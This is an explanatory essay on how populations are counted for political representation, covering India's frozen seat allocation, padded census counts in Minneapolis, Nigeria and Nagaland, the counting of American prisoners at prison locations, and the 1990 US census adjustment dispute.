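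The bill is not yet law. Because it changes how states are represented in Parliament, at least half of the state legislatures must ratify it before the president can sign it (Prokerala, *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026*, 2026). That means 14 of 28, and the ruling alliance governs 20 (Sultan, *Delimitation Bill gets Parliament nod*, 2026). Bihar, Andhra Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Manipur and Assam ratified it on 7 December (The Hitavada, *5 States ratify 132nd Constitutional Amendment*, 2026). Hindustan Times expected at least 13 more states to consider it that week (*Delimitation bill ratified by 5 states; more to follow*, 2026).

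The new bill helps sitting members by adding 272 seats, for a total of 815. It reserves a third of the total, also 272, for women, which leaves 543 open to anyone, as many as now. No state loses a seat, and the quota itself does not require any sitting man to give one up, though some may still lose their constituencies when boundaries are redrawn. Congress had likewise enlarged the House for a century so that slow-growing states would not lose seats.

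A larger chamber also has drawbacks. In a house of about 815, each member will have less time to speak and a smaller chance of winning the ballots that decide who may ask questions. Surya and Sriram also calculated that the April bill would raise the legal limit on the number of ministers from 81 to 122, because the constitution sets it at 15 percent of the Lok Sabha. The December bill enlarges the house by the same amount.

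### Incentives and unequal votes

Patel says that both principles in the Indian dispute have some basis in the constitution. One is that votes should have equal weight. The other is that states that slowed their population growth in line with national policy, and that pay more into the national budget, should not lose power for it. The freeze fully satisfies the second principle with respect to seats, because births, migration or a padded count cannot change any state's share.

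Few state governments probably needed the freeze as an incentive to slow population growth. A seat represented an average of 2.2 million people in 2011, and newborn children would take 18 years to reach voting age, so the prospect of gaining a seat was unlikely to influence a minister's decision to fund a family planning clinic. The fairness argument is better. Tamil Nadu slowed its population growth as asked, and could reasonably object to losing seven of its 39 seats, as it would if seats were reapportioned in a house of the present size. But the freeze leaves individual voters in Rajasthan and Bihar underrepresented, and most of them were not born when their states' family planning programmes fell behind Kerala's.

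Unequal representation also compounds while seats are frozen. Between 1971 and 2011, the number of people per seat grew about 1.3 percent a year faster in Rajasthan than in Kerala. At that pace, a seat in Rajasthan would represent about 2.8 times as many people as one in Kerala by 2051, and giving each state 50 percent more seats would not change the ratio. Birth rates have since fallen in the north too, so the ratio will probably be lower. The gap between California and Kansas widened about three times as fast, by 3.9 percent a year from 1910 to 1930, because people were moving to California as well as having children there.

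A freeze ignores population growth from migration as well as growth from births. When a family moves from Bihar to Chennai, in Tamil Nadu, the move does not change either state's share of seats in Parliament. So a rule meant to stop rewarding high birth rates also stops representation from following people who move for work.

The longer a freeze lasts, the more seats the states it protects would lose when it ends, and the more reason their members have to oppose ending it. In the United States in the 1920s, these members only had to prevent a law from passing. In India, ending the freeze early required two-thirds of those voting, so 182 members could block it if all 543 voted. The states that would lose seats in a house of the present size elect 214 members. Those 214 could have defeated the April bill on their own, though the 230 who did defeat it were not simply that group, because members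 vote mostly by party.

However, this does not explain why the freeze has lasted so long. It had an expiry date, after which seats would by default follow the census again. Extending it took a two-thirds vote in 2001 and another in 2026. The states that would gain seats from a new count could have blocked either extension, because they elect 272 members, half of the Lok Sabha. Bihar's legislature even voted to ratify the new extension, although it leaves the state with nine fewer seats than its population would earn in the enlarged house. The ruling alliance governs most of the states that lose by the freeze, and it wanted the women's quota in place by 2029. After the defeat in April, it could pass a larger house only if the states kept their old shares of seats.

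An expiry date is therefore weaker protection than it looks when the parties that would have to insist on it care more about something else. The 1929 Act has proved more durable, perhaps because it took effect before the gap between states had been growing for half a century, and because each census since has moved only a few seats.

India's freeze also removed states' incentive to inflate their census counts to gain seats in Parliament. The incentive remained within each state, where constituencies still depended on the count, and Nagaland's districts reported implausible growth in 2001.

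## Invented residents in Minnesota, Nigeria and Nagaland

Minneapolis and Saint Paul, in Minnesota, both padded their returns in the 1890 United States census, and federal officials corrected the count in less than four months. Nigerian politicians have accused each other of padding since the country's first census after independence, and Nigeria has never settled these disputes. In 2001, the Indian state of Nagaland reported so many people that the state government rejected the figure, and Nagaland had to wait until the next census for a corrected count.

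### Minneapolis and Saint Paul in 1890

Minneapolis had overtaken Saint Paul in the 1880 census with 46,887 residents, a lead of about 5,000. The 1890 count would affect how many legislators each city elected, and both cities wanted to be the largest in the state. American Heritage's *The Census War* (2025) describes how Minneapolis set up a Bureau of Information in April 1890 to find residents the census takers might miss.

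John Mason, a private detective spying for Saint Paul, joined the bureau's staff and later swore that he had spent most of his time there copying false information onto census forms. His boss, Edward Stevens, once gave him a list of names typical of various nationalities and told him to invent families to go with them. Mason made up 32 families with 122 members. According to Gigafact (2025), accusers also said that census takers had copied names from cemeteries and listed more than ten people in some homes.

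On 17 June a deputy US marshal arrested seven Minneapolis census takers and took them to Saint Paul with six sacks of papers. Robert Porter, the superintendent of the census, then examined the returns from both cities. In Minneapolis he found fictitious families and boarders, hundreds of invented addresses, and people listed both at home and at work. He found no conspiracy in Saint Paul, but its returns listed 275 people living in the railway station, 25 in a hotel barbershop, 78 in a house still under construction, and 34 in a one-storey dwelling of twelve feet by twenty.

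Porter ordered his own agents to count both cities again in August, and each recount took less than a week.

| | Minneapolis | Saint Paul |
|---|---|---|
| First count | 182,967 | 142,581 |
| People removed | 18,229 | 9,425 |
| Share removed | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Recount | 164,738 | 133,156 |

Porter later amended the totals slightly, and MNopedia's *This Day in Minnesota History* gives 164,581 for Minneapolis. Even without the invented residents, Minneapolis had over 30,000 more people than Saint Paul.

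The prosecutions achieved less than the recount. A federal grand jury indicted 33 census takers from the two cities. Joseph Vervais, who had counted the 275 people in the station, stood trial first. He said his supervisor had told him to count everyone present, and that he had expected colleagues to remove anyone already listed at home. The jury acquitted him. Stevens and one other man later pleaded guilty in a deal that freed the rest, and businessmen paid the two men's fines. Vervais may well have been telling the truth, since a census taker can inflate a count without inventing names by counting people where they don't usually live.

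### Seats and oil money in Nigeria

Nigeria became independent in 1960 with a mostly Muslim Northern Region and two southern regions, the West and the East, each with its own dominant party. *Technical and political aspects of the 2006 Nigerian population and housing Census* (Obono and Omoluabi, 2014) traces the rivalry over the census to the 1954 constitution, which used the latest colonial count to give the North half the seats in the federal parliament and split the rest equally between the West and the East.

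Oil gave the regions a second reason to want a high count. At independence, half of the oil revenue went to the region that produced it. In 1969 the military government took control of the oil money and began to share it partly by population. According to Nairametrics' *Census and its import to national growth* (2020), population carries a weight of 30 percent in the formula that divides federal revenue among the states.

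The table shows the disputed results in millions. It leaves out the 1991 census, which was less contentious.

| Census | Total | North | South | North's share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–53 | 30.4 | 16.4 | 14.0 | 54% | Colonial government used it to allocate seats |
| 1962 | 45 | 22 | 23 | 49% | Prime minister rejected it |
| 1963 | 55.6 | 29.8 | 25.8 | 54% | Federal government accepted it |
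| 1973 | 79.8 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 64% | Military government cancelled it |
| 2006 | 140.4 | 75 | 65 | 54% | President accepted it |

The three census results that governments accepted all gave the North about 54 percent of the population, and the two they threw out did not. The true share may be close to 54 percent, or politicians may have accepted a census only when it left the balance between North and South unchanged.

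The 1962 result threatened the North's majority in parliament. *Contested Numbers* (Serra and Jerven, 2021) reports that the federal census officer considered the returns false, mainly because the East's were too high and the West had submitted figures for only 5 of its 62 divisions. Newspapers in the East accused the North of continuing to count after the results were known. Prime Minister Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, whose party depended on northern votes, rejected the figures, dismissed the head of the census and ordered another count.

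Nigeria's prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, chaired the board that ran the 1963 census. In November, almost 150,000 enumerators counted 60.5 million people in four days. Census officials themselves thought this was too many and cut the total to 55.6 million. The board had planned checks against inflated counts. Two weeks before the census, enumerators had gone from house to house asking how many people lived there. In a sample of thirty small areas in each district, an inspector from another region also worked alongside the local enumerator. Officials could then compare the full count with the house count and with an estimate based on the sample.

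According to Michael Okpara, the premier of the East, who wanted the census annulled, only 57.5 percent of districts passed every test. By his figures, 57.4 percent of districts in the West failed at least one test, compared with 43.4 percent in the North, but northern districts that failed were more likely to fail them all. He also said that northern officials had known in advance which areas were in the sample. If so, they could have padded those areas as heavily as the rest, and the sample would have confirmed a false total.

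Okpara complained that northern enumerators had taken husbands' word for the number of women secluded at home. Ahmadu Bello, the premier of the North, answered that seclusion was more likely to cause women to be undercounted than overcounted. He also accused the East of refusing to reduce its figures for districts that had failed the tests. The East sued the federal government in the Supreme Court and lost. Obono and Omoluabi say the result did not change the division of seats, but *Nigeria's census has always been tricky*, published in The Conversation, reports that the East and the Mid-West, a region recently created from part of the West, lost five seats.

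The 1973 figures were even less plausible. If both they and the 1963 figures were right, the North had grown by 72 percent in ten years and the South by 10 percent. By 1975 the military government had cancelled the results, and Nigeria did not hold another census until 1991. A board of eight professionals ran the 1991 census, and Obono and Omoluabi consider its results fairly accurate.

### Lagos against the 2006 census

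Nigeria's 2006 census put Kano, the largest northern state, at 9,401,288 people and Lagos, the country's commercial centre, at 9,113,605. Lagos State's own count gave 17,553,924. The chairman of the National Population Commission, the federal body that runs the census, replied that a state breached the constitution if it published its own census, according to *Objections surface over Nigerian census results*, published by PRB, an American population research organisation.

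Accepting Lagos's figure without changing any other state's would have cut the North's share of the population from 54 percent to just under 51. It would also have given Lagos about 1.6 percentage points more of the revenue that the formula divides among states. Lagos therefore had as much reason as anyone to count high. PRB reports that before the census, the state's information commissioner said most residents would not accept a number below 15 million. But the official figure may have been too low. The census counted people where they were that week, and the census commission acknowledged that Nigerians migrate for censuses, so Lagos's count would have missed residents who travelled home to be counted.

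The commission had tried hard to prevent fraud. Enumerators took a thumbprint from each person they counted, and the scanners could detect photocopied forms. The commission moved senior staff and supervisors out of their home states. It also left out questions on religion and ethnicity.

Local politicians got around much of this because federal money arrived late. Staff dividing the country into enumeration areas went unpaid for months and relied on local governments for food and lodging. Many people in the field believed that more areas would mean a larger population, and the staff drew 662,180 areas instead of the planned 350,000. During the count, officials in several states reported that they had run out of forms, and four governors sent private jets to the capital for more. Every state later returned unused forms, more than a million in all. Police in Benue State arrested a local census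 official for allegedly selling forms for one million naira.

European Union monitors nevertheless judged the process credible. Obono and Omoluabi, who had worked on the EU monitoring mission, found strong motives and many opportunities for padding but did not estimate how much took place. In 2013 the National Census Tribunal annulled the results for 14 of Lagos's local government areas and ordered a recount, as reported in Channels Television's *Court Cancels 2006 Census Results Of 14 Councils In Lagos* (2013). By then, a recount could no longer show how many people had been there in March 2006.

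### Nagaland's hill districts

Nagaland, in north-east India, reported 1,990,036 people in 2001, about 64 percent more than in 1991, while India's population grew by about 21 percent. In 2011 Nagaland reported roughly half a percent fewer people than in 2001. Ankush Agrawal and Vikas Kumar write in The Hindu that no other state in independent India had lost population without a war, famine, disaster or other upheaval to explain it.

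Their main explanation is competition for seats in the state assembly. India's freeze fixed each state's share of the national parliament, but the government still planned to redraw assembly constituencies within Nagaland. On the 1991 figures, the hill districts, where Naga tribes dominate, stood to lose four seats to Dimapur, an industrial district on the plains with many non-tribal residents. On the 2001 figures, the hill districts would have lost only one.

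Officials found that most villages had exaggerated their numbers because they believed this would bring more development funding, according to The Morung Express. The Naga Hoho, the highest tribal council, said people had confused the census with the electoral roll. Tribes had already been competing to inflate the roll, and Agrawal and Kumar argue that this competition spread to the census in 2001.

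Neiphiu Rio, Nagaland's chief minister, estimated in 2005 that the count was 600,000 too high. His government rejected the figures and lobbied in vain for a new census, as The Morung Express' *Nagaland's CSS ghost economy* reports. But Rio said that a recount would not help, because villages and districts had warned that the numbers would go up.

In 2008 the national government postponed redrawing constituencies until after the first post-2026 census. The state government meanwhile asked tribal bodies, churches, village elders and students to help produce an honest count. In the 2011 census, the population of the hill districts fell by 5 percent while Dimapur's kept growing. Villages could still have inflated their counts to get development money, so the fall suggests that seats had been the stronger motive. But the state's campaign may also have contributed to the fall, and no comparison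 separates its effect from that of the postponement.

The 2011 count may still have been too high. If Rio was right that Nagaland had only 1.4 million people in 2001, the population would have had to grow about 3.5 percent a year to reach 1.98 million by 2011, a rate few populations reach without heavy immigration. Either Rio's estimate of the padding was too large or many invented residents were still on the list.

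### Signs of padding

A census office can begin by asking whether a population could have grown as fast as its returns say. Between two counts, a population changes only through births, deaths and migration:

later population = earlier population + births − deaths + net migration

Births minus deaths rarely increase a population by more than 4 percent a year. Nagaland's census returns implied annual growth of 5.1 percent in the 1990s. Country Studies' *Census History* calculates annual growth of 5.8 percent for Nigeria between the 1950s count and 1963, and almost 13 percent in some rural areas of the south-east.

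This test works poorly where many people are moving in. Minneapolis grew by 13.4 percent a year in the 1880s according to the recount, and by only slightly more, 14.6 percent, according to the padded count. The test also cannot show which of two counts is wrong. In Nigeria, northern politicians took a 71 percent rise in the East's population between 1953 and 1962 as proof of padding, but if the colonial census of 1953 had missed many easterners, an honest count in 1962 would also have shown a sharp rise.

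Age and sex can reveal padding because people who invent residents seldom get the mix right. In most populations the number of people aged 20 to 24 is close to the average of the two neighbouring age groups, so a ratio far from 1 needs an explanation:

age ratio = 2 × people aged 20–24 ÷ (people aged 15–19 + people aged 25–29)

War, migration and honest mistakes can also distort the ratio. Many rural Nigerians knew their age only roughly, and enumerators seldom had the calendars of historical events they were supposed to use to estimate it. Okpara complained in 1964 that the government had published its census figures before applying the age and sex tests.

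The ratio of males to females is a simple check on a census. The state totals in the Federal Republic of Nigeria Official Gazette's *Legal Notice on Publication of 2006 Census Final Results* (2009) give 103 males for every 100 females in Nigeria, 107 in Lagos and 111 in Kano. Men moving to cities for work could explain some of the surplus. Double counting could also explain some of it, because the census form had a line for an absent head of household. A man with three wives in three places could appear once in person and twice as an absentee, unless data processors removed the duplicates. The ratio would also rise if the count missed secluded women. Officials can use an unusual ratio to decide where to investigate, but they can't tell from it whether anyone lied.

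Household size gave a clearer sign in 2006. Each Nigerian form had room for eight people. Surveys had found that about 5 percent of households had exactly eight members, but in samples of the census returns the share reached 67 percent in Katsina State and 100 percent in parts of Ogun. An enumerator who wanted to add people without using another form could fill every line. In a trial census the previous year, households had averaged 6.2 members, against 5.1 in surveys. If the number of households was right, that difference would have inflated the population by more than a fifth. The commission's demographers had a method for handling these full forms, so some of the excess may not have reached the published totals.

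Other records can be used to check a census if nobody has padded them too. In Nagaland, officials planned schools using the inflated census and later found far fewer pupils than expected, as Rio recalled in The Hmars News' *Nagaland's Census Conundrum* (2026). Attendance was a useful check because inspectors could see the children. Voter rolls are less useful in both Nagaland and Nigeria. Naga tribes had inflated theirs, and Odinkalu (2026), in *Does Nigeria truly have over 103 million voters?*, questions Nigeria's register. Nigeria had 93.4 million registered voters at the last general election, but only 24.9 million votes were cast. Low turnout does not prove that the other names were false, but the register is too doubtful to confirm a census.

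The most direct way to check a census for invented residents is to revisit the places it counted. In a post-enumeration survey, a separate team visits a sample of areas soon after the census and compares the people it finds with the census list. Nigeria held such a survey in June 2006. The comparison can reveal both residents the census missed and listed people who don't exist. People whom a census office adds openly by statistical methods are different, because its records already mark them. A full recount, like Minnesota's, covers everyone, but it helps only if the people doing it have no stake in the result.

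### Who runs the recount

Porter's agents answered to Washington, which gained nothing if either city was larger. They also started both recounts within three months of the first count, when most of the real residents were still at their addresses. The recounts were expensive, and MPR News' *It's a playful rivalry now* (2019) notes that the United States did not yet have a permanent census bureau. But they lowered both cities' totals and left Minneapolis ahead, so neither city had much reason to keep fighting.

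In 1963, Nigeria's prime minister ran the recount, even though his party could lose its majority. The present constitution gives the census commission legal independence, but the president appoints its chairman and a commissioner for each state and the capital. After a census, the president takes the results to the Council of State, whose members include the state governors. If the council advises him to reject the results, he must do so, and every commissioner loses their post. The governors therefore help judge figures that determine their own states' revenue, and the commissioners have a strong reason to produce results the governors will accept.

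Obono and Omoluabi recommend a smaller board of professionals, like the one that ran the 1991 census. They are less impressed by the commentator Lles Leba's proposal that states pay the federal government according to their populations, which would make a high count costly, as Madison's direct tax would. They warn that states might then hide people, as Nigerians did in colonial counts, and that a more populous state cannot necessarily pay more.

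Nagaland's postponement is running out. The census due in 2027 is the first after 2026, so the hill districts could again lose seats. On the 2011 figures, they would lose six to Dimapur. In July 2026, as officials began listing houses, Rio warned against another flawed count, according to EastMojo's *What's at stake if Nagaland gets its census wrong again* (2026).

Nigeria had still not held another census by late 2026. The government indefinitely postponed the one planned for 2023 after spending nearly 200 billion naira on preparations, including more than 760,000 digital devices, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census* (2026). Only the president can set a new date. In July the chairman of a Senate committee promised a bill to guarantee a census every ten years, according to The Nigerian Observer's *NASS to push bill for fixed 10-year census cycle* (2026). Hassan-Wuyo's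 *Religious population claims* (2026) reports that in August the head of the Northern Christian Association asked the government to include a question on religion in the next census, which the 2006 census had left out to give religious groups less reason to inflate their numbers.

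## Prisoners counted where they are held

The American census counts prisoners at the prison or jail where they are held. They are real people whom an inspector could find there, unlike the invented families of Minneapolis, which a second visit could expose. The dispute is about whether a prison's neighbours should gain political weight from people whom the state has sent there and, almost everywhere, barred from voting.

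The Census Bureau's rule for the 2020 count, published in the Federal Register (2018), assigns people to their usual residence even if their legal or voting address is elsewhere or they would rather be counted somewhere else. The idea dates from the 1790 law for the first census, which required census takers to record people at their "usual place of abode". The Bureau treats the prison or jail as the usual residence of anyone held there on census day. Most states draw districts from these figures, and the prisoners stay in the local total for ten years. People in state prisons serve less than three years on average, according to *Prison Gerrymandering Distorts Representation*, a Brennan Center study (Herzig, 2026).

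The rule made little difference while few people were in prison. By 2020, after decades of growth, state prisons held nearly 1.1 million people, local jails 550,000 and federal prisons 150,000. Most arrests happen in metropolitan areas, but more than 70 percent of the prisons built since the 1970s are in rural towns, and almost two-thirds of state prisoners are held at least 100 miles from home. The census therefore counts many people from city districts as residents of rural ones. Only Maine, Vermont, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia let people vote from prison, and those prisoners must vote by post in the district of their last home address.

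Opponents call this prison gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing district lines for political advantage. It can happen without that intent, but The Washington Times (2012) describes research by Jason Kelly of Princeton, who concluded that state politicians had used prison populations to win and hold seats. A party that puts a prison in a district it already controls needs fewer voters to fill that district and can spread its other supporters across other districts.

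### Two votes in Anamosa

Anamosa, a town of about 5,700 people in eastern Iowa, used the 2000 census to divide itself into four council wards of roughly 1,400 people each. Ward 2 contained the state penitentiary. The Gazette (2005) reported that the ward had 1,321 prisoners and 58 other people.

In 2005 Bernie Keeney, who had represented the ward for 12 years, did not run again, and nobody else stood. Three of the ward's 65 registered voters wrote in a name, and Danny Young, a backhoe operator, won by two votes to one. *Census Bureau's Counting of Prisoners Benefits Some Rural Voting Districts* (Roberts, 2008) traced the two votes to Young's wife and a neighbour.

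The council member for any other ward represented about 1,400 residents who were not prisoners, while Young represented 58. If the same share of these residents could vote in each ward, a vote in Ward 2 counted about 24 times as much as a vote elsewhere in Anamosa (1,400 ÷ 58). The exact ratio is uncertain because Patrick Callahan, the city administrator, told the radio reporter in Russell's *Prisons and City Elections* that 140 people in the ward had a vote, which would lower the ratio to ten.

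Keeney said no prisoner had ever contacted him, though he thought the council's decisions affected prisoners and that the council had to "serve all citizens". When Roberts asked Young whether the prisoners were his constituents, Young replied, "They don't vote, so, I guess, not really."

After a 2007 referendum, Anamosa decided to abolish its wards from 2009 and have the whole town elect every council member, so it no longer mattered which ward contained the prison. Clarinda, also in Iowa, and Berlin, in New Hampshire, made the same change, according to the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against counting people at prisons.

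The same calculation works for any district if the others have equal counted populations and no prisoners:

weight of a resident = 1 ÷ (1 − prisoners' share of the district's population)

The table applies it to Anamosa and four other districts. The Tennessee figure comes from Roberts, the Florida and Rhode Island figures from Herzig, and the Louisiana figure from the Prison Policy Initiative (2025).

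| District | Prisoners' share | Weight of each other resident |
|---|---|---|
| Anamosa, Ward 2 | 96% | 24 |
| Lake County, Tennessee, a county commission district | 88% | 8.3 |
| Jefferson County, Florida, a county commission district | almost 40% | just under 1.7 |
| Cranston, Rhode Island, a city ward | about 25% | 1.3 |
| Louisiana House District 22 | about 12% | 1.14 |

### Effects on state legislatures

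A prison of 1,300 people can fill a ward in a small town, but a state legislative district usually has tens of thousands of residents. In *Shifting Power*, Remster and Kramer (2018) measured how counting prisoners where they are held affected the 203 districts of Pennsylvania's House of Representatives. They removed everyone in prisons and jails from the 2010 counts, then added state prisoners back to the counties they had come from and jail inmates back to the county that held them. Because the researchers had no street addresses for these people, they spread them across each county's census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau reports, according to where residents of the same race, ethnicity and education lived. They left out federal prisoners because most had come from other states.

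Most districts barely changed. Pennsylvania requires each district to be within 5 percent of the average, which was then about 62,600 people. After the adjustment, four districts were too small and four were too large. District 150, which contained a state prison and a county jail, lost 5,028 people, or 8 percent of an average district. Three of the four oversized districts were in Philadelphia. The average white resident's district lost 59 people, while the average Black resident's gained 353 and the average Latino resident's gained 313. These average changes were at most slightly more than half a percent of a district, so the distortion was serious in only a few places, but it consistently favoured white residents.

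Herzig used simulated maps to estimate how the rule affects the make-up of districts. For each of 11 states, a computer drew 5,000 maps of the lower house from census figures and another 5,000 from figures that placed state prisoners in their estimated home neighbourhoods. On average, moving the prisoners produced 14 more Black-majority districts across the 11 states, nearly six of them in Georgia. The number of Democratic-majority districts rose by only 0.2 per state. Herzig chose the states partly for their high incarceration rates and racial disparities, so the results can't simply be scaled up to the whole country. The effect on real maps may also differ from these averages, because politicians choose which maps to draw.

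Williamson and King (2022), in *Redistricting and Incarceration*, found a partisan effect in New York, which first counted prisoners at their home addresses for the maps it drew after the 2010 census. They compared 2,125 state legislative races between 2002 and 2020. Under the new maps, Democrats won more of the vote in districts where prisoners made up a larger share of the counted population, reversing the earlier pattern. They had also expected closer races and fewer uncontested ones, but winning margins grew and the change in uncontested races was not statistically significant.

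Their result for the Democratic vote is weaker than it looks. Before the change, the districts with high prisoner counts were those that contained prisons, usually in the countryside, but afterwards they were those that many prisoners had come from, usually in cities. The association would probably have shifted in the Democrats' favour even if every New Yorker had kept voting the same way and no election result had changed.

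### Where a prisoner lives

Before the 2020 census, the Census Bureau received 77,887 comments about prisoners. All but 24 asked it to count prisoners at home, and four supported counting them at the prison. This is poor evidence of public opinion, because 75,000 of the submissions on the residence rules were duplicates, according to the Bureau's *2020 Census Residence Criteria and Residence Situations*.

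The Bureau kept the rule. It replied that most people in prison live and sleep there most of the time, so any other address would fit the definition less well. It also said that drawing districts was the states' responsibility. The few commenters who agreed noted that prison sentences usually last more than a year and that the surrounding community provides emergency services, some policing and roads. They also warned that collecting home addresses would be a burden and that the census might miss prisoners in transit.

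Counting everyone where they sleep spares the Bureau from judging where each person belongs. The location is also easy to check. An enumerator can confirm that a prisoner is in a cell, whereas a home address depends on what the prisoner told the prison and how well its staff recorded it. Prisoners also can't travel to be counted elsewhere, as some Nigerians did in 2006.

But the Bureau already makes an exception for soldiers and federal employees abroad, whom it counts in their home states. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) the Supreme Court allowed this because people serving abroad may keep an "enduring tie" to home. Herzig argues that prisoners have at least as good a claim, since foreign service officers typically spend 20 years of a 30-year career abroad. The comparison is imperfect, because people serving abroad would otherwise be left out of the apportionment. Still, the exception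 shows that the Bureau can use a home address when it thinks the tie matters.

The argument about local services supports giving a prison town money for ambulances and roads, but it doesn't justify giving the town's other residents more voting power. Herzig expects counting prisoners at home to have little or no effect on federal funding for these districts, because the funding formulas depend on many things besides population.

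Ginsburg's reasoning in Evenwel, that representatives serve people who cannot vote, also fits prisoners badly. A child in the district usually has parents who vote there and may go to its schools, but a prisoner from another county often has no connection with it except the prison. In a survey that Herzig cites, Indiana legislators had to choose who was more truly their constituent, a prisoner held in their district with no other ties to it or a prisoner from their district held elsewhere. All 40 who answered chose the prisoner from their district.

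Federal courts have disagreed about how much this matters. In 2016 a district court struck down Jefferson County's map because the prisoners had no "representational nexus" with the commissioner for their district. The same year, an appeals court let Cranston keep its ward.

The prison's neighbours may also want different things from the prisoners. This may be one reason a critic quoted in Law360's *The Push To End 'Prison Gerrymandering' Gains Momentum* called the practice "unnervingly reminiscent" of the three-fifths compromise. The two New York state senators who led opposition to reforming the state's harsh drug sentencing laws had more than 17 percent of the state's prisoners in their districts. They may have opposed the reform anyway, but shorter sentences would eventually have reduced their districts' official populations.

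### States that use home addresses

By 2026, sixteen states had adopted rules to count prisoners at home when drawing state legislative districts:

- Maryland and New York started after the 2010 census.
- California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Nevada, New Jersey, Virginia and Washington passed laws in time for the maps that followed the 2020 census.
- Montana, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island did the same for those maps through their redistricting commissions. Montana has since passed a law, but the other two could go back to the census figures.
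- Illinois, Maine and Minnesota have passed laws that will apply after the 2030 census.

Ten of the sixteen also use home addresses for congressional districts. Minnesota's law, which the governor signed in May 2024, covers local governments too, according to the Prison Policy Initiative (2024).

To make the adjustment, a state gets each prisoner's last address from its corrections department and finds the census block that contains it. It then subtracts one person from the prison's block and adds one to the home block. Redistricting Data Hub's *Statewide Prison Gerrymandering Reforms in the 2021 Redistricting Cycle* (2023) reports that in Allegany County, Maryland, the state subtracted 2,359 people from the blocks that contained prisons and jails and added 105 to the rest of the county. This lowered the county's population count from 68,106 to 65,852.

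These adjustments can determine whether a map meets the usual 10 percent limit on population differences between districts. Redistricting Data Hub calculates that seven of the thirteen states that made them after 2020 had at least one legislative map that would have exceeded the limit under the original census figures.

States differ in how they count a prisoner whose home address they cannot place. Colorado, Virginia and Washington count the prisoner at the prison, so people living near the prison keep some of their extra weight. California, Montana and New York remove the prisoner from every district, which takes that weight away but adds nothing to the prisoner's home district. Wessler and Kajstura (2024), in *States were incredibly successful at reallocating incarcerated people to their home addresses*, report how many state prisoners each state counted at home.

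| State | People in state prisons | Counted at home | Share | Main reason for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 122,730 | 122,393 | 99.7% | Address unknown or in another state |
| New York | 42,492 | 39,027 | 92% | Staff could not locate the address |
| Nevada | 12,214 | 7,826 | 64% | State did not explain most failures |
| Montana | 2,840 | 1,286 | 45% | No address on record |
| Rhode Island | 2,618 | 1,074 | 41% | State excluded people with two years or more left to serve |

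Careful work can recover many bad addresses. New York's staff corrected misspelled street names and looked for house numbers in online street photographs. In Montana, however, 1,389 prisoners had no address on record, and others had given a post office box or another jail. Prisons often leave the address blank for people who were homeless when they arrived, or write "homeless". The census can count homeless people outside prison where they are staying, but a redistricting office with only a blank field cannot work out years later where a prisoner used to stay.

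The success rates also leave out most people in federal prisons and local jails. Redistricting Data Hub finds that the twelve states that published adjusted figures together counted only 55 percent of all incarcerated adults at a home address. Nine states asked the federal Bureau of Prisons for its prisoners' addresses, but none received them. The bureau told New Jersey that the request did not qualify because it was not for law enforcement.

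A state also cannot add a prisoner to another state's population. Only the Census Bureau could do that for the whole country. It proposed new criteria for usual residence in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026). Redistricting Data Hub thinks that counting all prisoners at home could move a House seat between states, but the net effect on each state is unknown without federal prisoners' home addresses. New York lost a seat by 89 people in 2020, when its federal prisons alone held 3,926.

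## People added by statistics

Every census misses some people and counts others twice. A census office can leave these errors in its total, or it can estimate them and add people it did not count. The corrected total may be more accurate, but somebody has to choose how to calculate it, and that choice can change which state gets a House seat. American courts have let the Census Bureau estimate missing data for individual addresses but have stopped it from using a sample survey to correct the state totals that decide House seats.

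### Measuring an undercount

The U.S. Census Bureau (2022) has used post-enumeration surveys to check its counts since 1950. It added a second check, demographic analysis, with the 1960 census. Demographic analysis estimates the national total from records of births, deaths and migration, but it is of little use for checking individual states' counts because people move freely between states.

To get an estimate from a post-enumeration survey, clerks search the census records for the people counted in the survey, as the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next.

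Suppose the census lists 92 people in a neighbourhood, and checks show that two of the records are duplicates, which leaves 90. The survey team finds 80 people, and 72 of them are on the census list. The census therefore reached 72 ÷ 80, or 90 percent, of the people in the survey. If it reached the same share of everyone else, the neighbourhood has 100 residents:

estimated population = correct census records × people in the survey ÷ people on both lists = 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

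| | In the survey | Not in the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the census list | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Not on the census list | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Nobody has seen the two people on neither list. Their number comes from assuming that missing the census does not make a person more likely to miss the survey. The census missed ten people but included two duplicates, so the net undercount is eight.

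The assumption often fails. If another ten residents avoid all officials, the true population is 110 but the estimate is still 100. Missed matches raise the estimate. If clerks fail to match three people because their names are misspelled, the number on both lists falls from 72 to 69 and the estimate rises from 100 to 104.3.

The Bureau also has to extend its results to places the survey never visited. For the 1990 census it divided the population into 1,392 groups by region, race, age, sex and whether people owned or rented their homes, and estimated a correction for each. It would then have applied each correction to everyone in the group, even though the census had probably missed a larger share of the group in some towns than in others.

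### The refusal to adjust the 1990 census

By the Bureau's revised estimates, the 1990 census missed a net 1.6 percent of the population, or about four million people. The rate was 0.7 percent for non-Hispanic white residents, 4.6 percent for Black residents, 5.0 percent for Hispanic residents and 12.2 percent for Native Americans on reservations. Cities with large minority populations wanted the Bureau to correct the count, and New York had sued before the census began.

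In July 1991 the Secretary of Commerce, Robert Mosbacher, refused to adjust the 1990 census. The Census Bureau's director, Barbara Bryant, and most of its expert committee had favoured adjustment, which would have moved one House seat each from Wisconsin and Pennsylvania to California and Arizona.

Mosbacher accepted that the adjusted figures were probably closer to the true national total but doubted that they were more accurate about each state's share, which determines its seats. An adjustment can improve the total while making the shares less accurate. Suppose two states have a million residents each and the census counts 950,000 in both. It has missed 100,000 people but has the shares exactly right. Adjusting the counts to 1,000,000 and 970,000 makes the total much more accurate but gives the first state 50.8 percent of the population instead of 50.

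Mosbacher also worried that officials could choose a model for its political result, because reasonable models divided the seats differently and they could work out each result in advance. He did not think this had influenced the Bureau in 1991, but he feared it would tempt later administrations.

The Bureau then discovered that a computer error had added about a million people to its first estimate of the undercount. That error alone would have moved the seat from Pennsylvania to Arizona. It shows how easily a programming mistake could have decided a seat, but it doesn't prove that Mosbacher's stated reasons were right, because he had not known about it.

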